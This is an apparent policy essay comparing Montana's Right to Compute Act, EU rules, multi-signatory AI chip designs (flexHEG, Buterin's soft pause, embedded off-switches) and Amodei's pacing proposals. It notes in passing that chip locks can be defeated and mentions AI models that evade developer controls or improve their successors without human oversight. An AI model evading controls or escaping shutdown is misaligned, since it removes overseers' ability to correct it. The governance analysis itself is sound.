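In practice, people have used the Act to fight over land, water and electricity. According to *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026), Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project. But county officials were not sure they could legally regulate it. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, who chairs the Yellowstone County Commission.

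Elsewhere, Missoula County's commissioners went ahead with a one-year moratorium on data-centre proposals, which they approved unanimously in July 2026 (Amestoy, 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*). In November they accepted a study of the centres' effects and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). Such a study could help the county show that its eventual rules are necessary.

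The city of Missoula went further in October and adopted an ordinance to keep data centres from expanding within its limits. The ordinance broadened the city's definition of a data centre to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued the city on November 4.

Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, reports that the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group from Arizona, represents CubCloud. The institute argues that the city has no compelling interest in stopping CubCloud's expansion, and that a blanket restriction which catches the company can't be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. The city could answer that the Act counts nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, but it would still have to explain why limits on noise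 and light would not have been enough.

The case will be a useful test of how strictly judges read the Act, but it won't reveal much about AI safety rules. Unlike a city, which can measure the noise from a cooling fan, a state that wants to limit training runs has to prove a danger that may not have appeared anywhere yet.

### Bills in other states

By late April 2026 the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that opposes state laws overriding local government, was tracking twelve AI bills in nine states. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) links all twelve to the right to compute, but the group's own *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists only five in that category. None of the five had become law by late April.

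| State | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | General right to compute | Law since April 2025 |
| Arizona (HB 2342) | Stops local governments from restricting computing at home | Law since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire (CACR 6) | Constitutional amendment | Failed in the House |
| New Hampshire (HB 1124) | General right to compute | Sent for further study in 2026, not enacted |
| Ohio (HB 392) | Right against agencies and local governments | Out of committee, no House vote by August 2026 |
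| South Carolina (H 4657) | General right to compute | Introduced, not moving in April 2026 |
| Virginia (HB 1521) | General right to compute | Introduced, not moving in April 2026 |

Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records how the second New Hampshire bill ended. The Ohio House of Representatives is the source for the Ohio bill's status.

The New Hampshire amendment would have been the strongest of these measures, because an ordinary statute could not have overridden it. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is more cautious and leaves the legislature out of its definition of a state agency. But it would forbid agencies to enforce a restriction that fails the test, so if the legislature passed a compute cap without writing in an exception, agencies might be unable to enforce it.

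Most of the bills follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. Free-market think tanks have also pushed for such laws. The Frontier Institute was behind Montana's Act, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, and the Reason Foundation both support the Ohio bill, although the Reason Foundation asks for two improvements in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025).

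Supporters and critics of right-to-compute laws both say they are resisting large companies. Keith Ammon, who sponsored New Hampshire's amendment, told Pluribus News that he drafted it largely in response to Biden's AI order, which he thought might favour the biggest developers over start-ups. "We don't want three giant companies controlling the whole space," he said. Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reports critics' concern that the laws will mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and towns can do about their AI projects.

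Both sides are partly right. A licence for training could keep out Ammon's start-ups, but the Broadview dispute suggests that owners of very large sites can benefit from the Act before any court has applied it.

### Whether the right would block good safety rules

Critics object most to how high the bar is. The forum post *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* (ohjeez, 2026) quotes a commentator named Wilcox, who says that "most oversight can't clear that bar" and expects legal challenges even to pre-release safety testing of models. A court could also suspend a rule while it considers a challenge.

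Montana's legislature gave critics another reason for concern when it removed a shutdown requirement from the bill. As MultiState recounts, the original version required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators now need only a risk management policy, which they may write after deploying the system.

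Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, reply in *Right to compute explained* that the right protects only lawful computing and that fraud and sabotage remain illegal. They argue that governments should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity, and give California's SB 1047 as an example of infringement. They accept that the bill's thresholds would have reached only the largest developers, but fear that it would have made lower thresholds easier to pass later.

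Their principle works well for harms that a court can punish afterward, but less well for the catastrophes that Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for. A legislature could also answer the slippery-slope argument simply, by setting a floor below which no agency may regulate. That would protect small users without putting a family's home server and a billion-dollar cluster under the same test.

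For now the objection is more serious in principle than in practice, because frontier developers can train elsewhere and the main compute controls in the United States are federal. It would matter much more if Congress or states with many large data centres adopted the same test.

### Who should have to prove the case

ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praises the bill because it "flips that burden onto the government". The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in AI safety.

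Suppose 1,000 models cross a threshold and ten of them are dangerous. The evidence settles 60% of cases correctly in both the dangerous and harmless groups and leaves the other 40% open. If developers bear the burden of proof, they lose all the open cases, so 396 harmless models are restricted and no dangerous model goes unrestricted. If the government bears it, four dangerous models go unrestricted but no harmless ones are restricted. Putting the burden on developers is therefore better if missing a dangerous model is more than 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

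Who should bear the burden of proof then depends on how much the restriction costs. If needless testing costs a developer $2 million, the burden should fall on developers as long as a missed model does more than about $200 million of harm. If the government instead blocks a training run worth $50 million, the harm would have to exceed about $5 billion. This supports Europe's choice to make developers prove their case, since they risk only extra duties.

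A serious catastrophe would cost far more than $5 billion, so anyone who accepts these numbers should want developers to bear the burden of proof, even when they stand to lose their compute. But this depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one in 100,000 is dangerous, a missed dangerous model would have to do about $5 trillion of harm to justify blocking runs on inconclusive evidence. People who disagree about the burden of proof often really disagree about how common dangerous models are.

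The burden of proof should also depend on who holds the evidence. A developer knows more than the Commission about how it trained its model, and making the developer prove its case gives it a reason to share that knowledge. But when BIS refuses a licence because of an intelligence report, the government knows more than the applicant, which supports putting the burden on the authorities, as the Court of Justice did in Kadi's case.

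### How the two laws score

The marks for Montana describe what the Act adds to other state law.

| Test | EU: text | EU: practice | Montana: text | Montana: practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Contestability | Strong | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Reviewability | Strong | Unknown | Strong | Unknown |
| Sunset | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Resistance to capture | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Unknown |
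| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The EU gets a strong mark for contestability partly because general EU law requires the Commission to give reasons and hear the other side. Montana's Act doesn't require an agency to warn an owner, give reasons or consider a reply, so the owner's first chance to use the Act may be in court. Neither law requires a second body to agree to a decision, so the Commission classifies models alone and any Montana city or county can impose a restriction by itself.

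Both laws partly resist capture because they limit the grounds for a decision. The EU's numerical threshold leaves less room for favouritism, but secrecy about objections makes any favouritism harder to detect. In Montana, a city would struggle to justify a restriction that singled out one company's rival, although the Act doesn't require officials to disclose their contacts with either company.

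Montana could adopt the European procedure and make an agency give written reasons and answer objections before a restriction takes effect. That would help a small company that can't afford to sue. The EU could adopt Montana's burden of proof for objections that take too long to resolve. For example, if the Commission had not answered an objection within 90 days, the extra duties could stop applying until it showed that the model was dangerous.

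## Chips that obey several signatories

The European Commission and a Montana city can each act alone. Some engineers would instead divide the power by building AI chips that accept new rules, or keep running, only when several named parties have signed. No government could then switch off another's data centres by itself. But the chip would provide no way to appeal, so its owner would depend on what the signatories agree on or fail to agree on.

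### A second processor beside the AI chip

The most developed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The researcher David Dalrymple had the original idea, and *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) presented it as a route to "genuinely multilateral control" of frontier AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. It is the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

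In this design, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can count operations, encrypt results and block work that breaks a rule. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper detector triggers the erasure of the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

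In its milder use, the hardware restricts nobody. The guarantee processor can sign a statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10^26 operations to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the work. States could exchange such statements and leave enforcement to diplomacy. In the stronger version, the processors enforce a common set of rules. For example, they might block any training run above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test.

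The rules change only through a software update. Each approver (a party whose signature counts) has a private key, and the manufacturer puts the matching public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. The processor counts one valid signature per approver and installs the update if there are enough. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), provides sample code for this check.

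An update can also change the list of approvers. If every approver has to sign, none can be removed without their own consent, but if a majority is enough, the majority could remove the minority.

### The basic configuration

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a configuration that they consider simple and likely workable. The approvers are a small number of major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules lasts for a limited time, for example three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

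Permissions that expire make chip owners keep up with the rules. If updates were optional, an owner could ignore a new restriction and keep following the old rules. An "off" signal wouldn't work either, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a distant chip is to stop renewing its permission.

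Suppose the Malaysian university's 800 chips worked this way. Every three months, staff would load a new file, from a storage device if the cluster had no internet connection. They wouldn't have to ask for permission or say what the cluster was for, and the approvers might never have heard of the university. If staff missed the deadline, the chips would stop working until someone loaded the file.

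Because each version lasts three months, owners can put off installing a new restriction until the old version runs out. A shorter lifetime would bring restrictions into force sooner but make more work for everyone.

### Who can block and who can hold others hostage

Suppose blocs A, B and C are the three approvers, and the current rules expire on April 1. In March, A and B propose a ban on training runs above 10^27 operations. C's developers are about to start one, so C refuses to sign and the ban fails. What happens on April 1 depends on how many signatures it takes to extend the old rules.

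| Signatures needed to extend | Who can block a new rule | Who can lock every chip by refusing to extend | Who could secretly keep old rules alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any bloc | Only all three together | Any bloc |
| Two of three | Any bloc | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| All three | Any bloc | Any bloc | Only all three together |

If an extension needs all three signatures, C can not only block the ban but also demand access to A's best models, threatening to let every chip in the world lock if A refuses. Under the majority rule, A and B can extend the old version without C, so the threat fails.

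The majority rule gives that power to pairs of blocs. A and B could now tell C to accept the ban or see all the chips lock, because C can't extend the rules alone. A's and B's own chips would lock too, so the threat is believable mainly if they would lose less than C, which could happen if they owned more old hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which one approver finds a way to break the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's.

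Letting any one bloc extend the rules would end the hostage problem but make cheating easier. If all three blocs learned of a new danger and signed the ban, bloc C could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto chips in a few of its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer version existed.

Aarne and Petrie consider two technical remedies. In the first, chips could prove remotely which version they are running and block any return to an older one. But C might claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had really moved them to a secret site. In the second, the approvers could keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that number every signature, so that nobody could sign two conflicting versions. How this would work in detail still needs research.

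A majority seems the best choice for extensions, though with only three approvers, two could coerce the third. Adding approvers would reduce that risk but make new rules harder to pass, because the approver most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can be. Negotiations would also take longer, which matters because AI is changing quickly.

The approvers could instead pass new rules by a vote, under which a state would keep a veto only if it held at least n − k + 1 of the n votes. Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise agree to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Smaller states might share a single approver's seat. Malaysia would then share one signature with other states, and the university would have to lobby Malaysia.

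Whether states would join is uncertain. But Aarne and Petrie's simple model suggests that two rival blocs would stick to an agreement if they believed an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, valued winning it at no more than 1.5 times the status quo, and believed the first to defect would have less than about a 74% chance of winning.

### Protections for owners who hold no key

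Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to limit what the approvers can do, but say that most would be hard to build.

One safeguard is a baseline of computation that is always allowed. When its rules expired, a chip would fall back to restricted use instead of locking. Small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside could run anything. Larger ones could run work that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a model that had passed its safety tests. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. It would also reduce the leverage a signatory gains by withholding approval, because ordinary uses of AI would continue during a deadlock.

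The university's cluster would probably be too big for the unrestricted category. The suggested limit is roughly the computing power criminals could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. But the medical department could keep using an approved model.

Aarne and Petrie call the baseline very challenging for early versions of the technology, though perhaps possible later. If the approvers can't take the baseline away, they also can't force owners to close any loopholes in it. A model that looked safe when the authorities approved it might prove dangerous years later. Aarne and Petrie add that the level is hard to choose, since setting it high leaves little to govern, while setting it low protects hardly anybody.

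Another idea is to build in limits on future rules, such as a ban on any rule that puts one state at a disadvantage. States might then be less afraid to accept majority voting. But a processor can't check whether a rule puts a state at a disadvantage. A cap on a certain chip design, for example, may affect only one country without naming it. Judges interpret similarly vague limits in constitutions case by case, but Aarne and Petrie offer no technical way to do the same.

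They think a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, would be more feasible. The approvers could get much the same effect by making updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would protect the university from a later rule that made its chips report to a foreign server.

The drawback is that the first version of the rules has to be strict enough for dangers nobody has seen yet. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious accident, new chips might block all work above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. If better algorithms later made smaller runs dangerous, the approvers couldn't lower the limit. Owners could also decline security fixes. The most practical of these safeguards against abuse would therefore work best with rules that start out very restrictive.

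All this assumes the same rules apply to every chip. The hardware could also require an operating licence for each device, which would let a government cut off the university alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so the chips would stop only if all of them refused. That would protect the university very well, but a dangerous user would also need a licence from only one friendly government.

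### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to rule out licences for individual devices. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) considered what he would support if AI were extremely dangerous and superintelligence might be only five years away. He would first choose legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would choose a global "soft pause" button.

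Vitalik Buterin proposes putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware. To keep running, the hardware would need a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. He doesn't name the bodies. The same signatures would work on every device. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI* quotes him as saying there would be "no practical way to authorize one device to keep running" without authorising all the others.

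The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. The remaining compute would be in laptops, games consoles and other hardware without the lock. Buterin argues that this capability would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He also thinks the nuisance of collecting weekly signatures would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

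Buterin insists that each set of signatures authorize either every device or none, mainly because of armies. He considers them the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them. If one set of signatures covers every device, a government can't keep its military's chips running while everyone else's stop. He dislikes export controls for similar reasons, since they are based on the assumption that one side can be trusted and the other can't.

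The technique can't stop a government with its own chip factories from making chips without the lock. Buterin would rely on random checks to catch this. He also describes the pause as a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

The button would be weak at first, since it could stop only chips that contained the lock. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, chips with the lock would provide 90% of that power after a little over three years and 99% after almost seven. Retiring old chips would shorten these times somewhat.

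### One signature for every chip, or one for each

Signatures that work on every device are hard to design, because an owner might save old ones and reuse them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids this by tying each licence to a particular chip. His design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each controlling a small but essential operation, such as routing data. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, that part of the chip stops working.

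The circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser replies with a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

But the random number that prevents reuse also means that the authoriser now receives a separate request for every chip and can refuse any of them. This allows the targeting that Buterin wants to exclude. Several parties could share the key, as Petrie suggests, but they could still agree to cut off a single owner.

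Buterin's version would need some other way to reject old signatures. If the chips only counted signatures, an owner could leave spare chips switched off for a year, save 52 weeks of signatures, and use them to run the chips throughout a year-long pause. To prevent this, each chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't tamper with. Petrie and Aarne mention a similar risk for flexHEG chips that count operating cycles instead of keeping time.

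Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) have also proposed a way to pause chips. According to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they would combine licences with a chip registry and caps that halt a chip after a set number of operations. A registry makes smuggling easier to detect, but it also lets the authorities see whose chips they would be stopping.

### Expiry that works against the owner

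In both designs, the expiry date ends the owner's permission but leaves the signatories' power in place, whereas a statutory sunset ends the power itself. The computers stop if Buterin's three bodies are deadlocked at the end of the week.

Computing therefore continues only if all three bodies sign every week, so any one of them can stop it by not signing. A strike, a hacked office or a funding dispute at one body could stop it just as a deliberate refusal would. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental stoppage in a year would be about 14%.

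FlexHEG's basic configuration is safer in this respect, because a majority can extend the rules and nobody has to sign more than about four times a year. Petrie also recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips immediately. He warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again.

The designers have a good reason for making expiry work this way, since owners can block any "off" signal. But they could still add a true sunset by building chips that stop needing signatures after a certain age. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A lock that opened after six years would therefore free the university's ageing cluster while barely weakening control of the frontier.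 The risk is that someone might gather very large numbers of old chips, or that better algorithms might let old chips do dangerous things. Neither Buterin's sketch nor the basic flexHEG configuration includes such a sunset.

### Nobody to single out, and nobody to appeal to

Under the soft pause, no official can stop the university's chips without stopping its rival's as well. The university therefore can't suffer the kind of refusal it got from the hypothetical agency, whether because an official confuses it with a smuggler or wants to do its rival a favour. An individual appeal would have nothing to correct. This probably protects a small institution with no lawyers better than most of the appeals available under American export law.

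The protection disappears if the three bodies stop everyone's chips. They don't have to give reasons, hear objections or submit to a court, and they may sit in three different countries. A judge in one country might order the body there to sign, but the chips would still need the other two signatures. The university would lose about $39 million of computing in a year, at the 2024 rental price used earlier, and it couldn't rent replacements because other data centres would have stopped too.

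Pettit's tough-luck test helps to separate a worldwide stoppage from a refusal aimed at the university alone, because the university could more easily accept the worldwide stoppage as bad luck. But the three bodies would still have the power to stop everybody at will, and spreading the harm fairly doesn't show that the decision was right.

Because the signatures are all-or-nothing, the bodies also couldn't stop one reckless laboratory without stopping hospitals too, so they might hesitate too long in an emergency. Buterin wants the extra time for work on defences against AI attacks and new diseases, but some of that work would need large computers.

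### Nuclear locks and too many vetoes

Sastry and colleagues had already discussed a more selective kind of shared control in 2024, applied to individual training runs. Chips would start a large run only after every party had signed that specific run. The parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that the countries that make advanced chips add such a feature in the third phase of a treaty, after research has made it affordable.

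Sastry and colleagues compare chips that need several signatures to nuclear weapons fitted with permissive action links, locks that more than one authorised person must open. These locks reduce the danger from one person's mistake or malice. The comparison is a good argument for requiring several signatures, but it is a poor guide to what should happen when one is missing. A nuclear weapon that stays locked does no harm, whereas locking a data centre may cut off a hospital's records. The comparison fits training runs much better than general computing, because a developer can usually wait to start a run.

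Sastry and colleagues worry that shared control could concentrate power as well as spread it, since any party with a veto could hold up technical progress alone. They point out that well-meant vetoes have often blocked useful projects, including some that served the goals behind the vetoes. The parties would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the developer would want to keep much of that information secret. The paper calls the proposal speculative and says perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it.

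Buterin's signatories don't need to know anything about anyone's work, which removes the problem of secrecy. They would have to judge the state of AI as a whole, but the essay doesn't specify what evidence they should use.

### How far the hardware has got

Neither design is ready to use. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and classed counters that meter a chip's operations, including Petrie's off-switch and flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Nvidia's H100 already contains performance counters, but the company designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the firmware.

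Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That now looks out of reach for purpose-built chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If the leading chipmakers had started when he published, they would have finished between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne themselves estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins. AI tools may speed up the design work, but they can do less to shorten the years it takes for new chips to replace old ones.

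It would be quicker for a manufacturer to change the firmware on existing chips so that they need a periodic licence, or for a third party to replace the network card in each server with one that acts as a guarantee processor. Both options are easier to defeat. An attacker with physical access can sometimes get a chip to accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks the signature.

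Physical security may be the hardest part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that leading AI chips lack the dedicated security modules found in some other equipment. A hardware expert told its researchers that security specialists had broken every such module they had got hold of. Petrie's thousands of separate circuits are meant to make this much more laborious, but so far they are only a design. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop verification hardware, which suggests that IFP doesn't expect the market to supply it unaided.

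### How the two designs score

The flexHEG marks are for the basic configuration, in which all approvers must sign new rules and a majority can extend existing ones. Neither design has a record of use to score.

| Test | FlexHEG: text | Soft pause: text |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Strong | Strong |
| Contestability | Partial | Absent |
| Reviewability | Absent | Absent |
| Sunset | Absent | Absent |
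| Resistance to capture | Partial | Partial |
| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Partial | Partial |

FlexHEG gets its mark for contestability because its design is open to inspection, so an owner could find out which rule blocked a piece of work, though the owner still has no right to a reply. It keeps its strong mark for privacy as long as the guarantee processor, which can see everything that passes through the chip, reveals only what the owner chooses to prove.

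Both designs resist capture by making it hard to favour one user. A company that wanted to hurt a competitor through flexHEG would need a rule that every approver would sign, and rival states rarely want to help the same company. But neither design limits the reasons a signatory may give for refusing to sign, so a company or ruling party with influence over one of Buterin's bodies could threaten to stop the world's data centres.

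The two schemes get the same mark for pluralism, but they give a single signatory different powers. One flexHEG approver can block a new rule but can't stop the chips, while any one of Buterin's three bodies can stop them all. Buterin could reduce that danger by requiring only two of the three signatures to keep the chips running, although a pause would then need two bodies to agree. FlexHEG could be made more contestable without new hardware if the approvers published each proposed rule a month before signing it and answered objections from the people whose chips it would bind.

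## Government power to block a training run

A government can stop a training run without new chips, because it can order any laboratory within its borders to stop. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the most about the government's role.

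### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is an early outline for a law, not a bill. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes its main provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each laboratory and check that its safety practices operate as described. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

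The government could then block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The remaining principles are a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one, and limits on models whose abilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train.

The outline is strongest on evidence. An agency would have the company's assessment, independent test results and reports from people inside the company, which is far more information than BIS usually has about a foreign chip buyer.

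On appeals, Amodei wants decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That is close to the aim of contestability, but the phrase doesn't specify whether a laboratory could read the evaluators' report, how long it would have to reply, or whether anyone outside the agency could overrule the decision.

Ordinary American law would fill some of the gap. If Congress gave the power to an agency and left the Administrative Procedure Act in place, a laboratory could ask a judge to review the agency's file, as Xiaomi did. If Congress instead copied the 2018 export statute's exemption from that Act, no judge would examine the facts of the laboratory's case, as happened to Changji Esquel. This drafting choice would probably matter more to a laboratory than anything in the five principles.

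Officials can also stop models without a purpose-built law. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The episode is a reason to settle the procedure in advance, though it is not a precedent for halting training because those models were already in use.

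### The waiting period

AI developers already use their models to write code and filter data for the next generation. Amodei fears that models could come to build their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he calls full recursive self-improvement. He would therefore bar companies from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for a set period. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a "qualified agency" could extend it substantially.

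The company could still test the new model during the wait, so evaluators would have two or three months to find problems before they could spread to a successor. The rule would also apply without a finding that a particular model was dangerous, which leaves less to argue about than an order to stop a run.

However, someone has to decide what "significantly greater" means. A company could release ten small improvements and claim that none was significant. Lifland assumes, generously by his own account, that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

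*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, the 14-day wait has a median effect of about two to four weeks if the company keeps to it. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

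### Why the outline hardly uses compute

In September, Amodei suggested slowing frontier AI development either by limiting the compute that companies spend on research into new capabilities or by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

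The outline barely counts as compute governance inside the United States. The compute controls that Amodei supports are aimed abroad. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills he wants Congress to pass, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

Lifland would rather cap the compute used for AI research. He accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects those decisions to involve contested judgement calls, because risk assessment is not yet a reliable science.

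A laboratory can contest the facts more easily under a compute cap than under a capability threshold. If it is accused of using 10^26 operations, it can produce its logs, and an inspector can count its chips. Under a capability threshold, the laboratory has to dispute a forecast if officials conclude that a model is too capable for its safeguards. Unusually good safeguards would then be its best argument, though they would not help it under a cap. A capability threshold also gives officials more discretion to ignore the laboratory's defence.

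OpenAI's leaders also want progress past each threshold to depend on showing that safeguards are sufficient. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay gives the government no role, so it isn't clear whom the developer would have to convince.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In September he had argued that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

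In a Washington Examiner column, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026), Doescher makes the commercial version of the charge, arguing that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning.

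The motive exists. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). Parekh notes that its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors expected from a law.

Amodei anticipated the charge of regulatory capture, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when critics accused it of seeking capture. His November outline also contains two provisions that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request. Federal law would mainly set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and caused harm. In answer to Sacks, Amodei argues that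 liability should accompany regulation because it can't ensure safety alone. This is persuasive for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for them afterwards.

The best evidence for capture is a draft federal bill from October that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Laboratories could have paid their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

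Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and found it inadequate. The company then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Parekh reads the November outline as allowing the government to stop a run even without an imminent risk.

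The charge of capture fails for now under Carpenter and Moss's standard because Congress has passed neither the draft nor the outline, so no policy has changed. The October draft meets one part of their test, since a regulated company acted to shape the limits on its own regulator. If Congress had passed it in that form, critics would have had a reasonable case for weak capture. But the draft would have helped Anthropic by restraining the government, not by keeping competitors out, which is the usual complaint against AI licensing.

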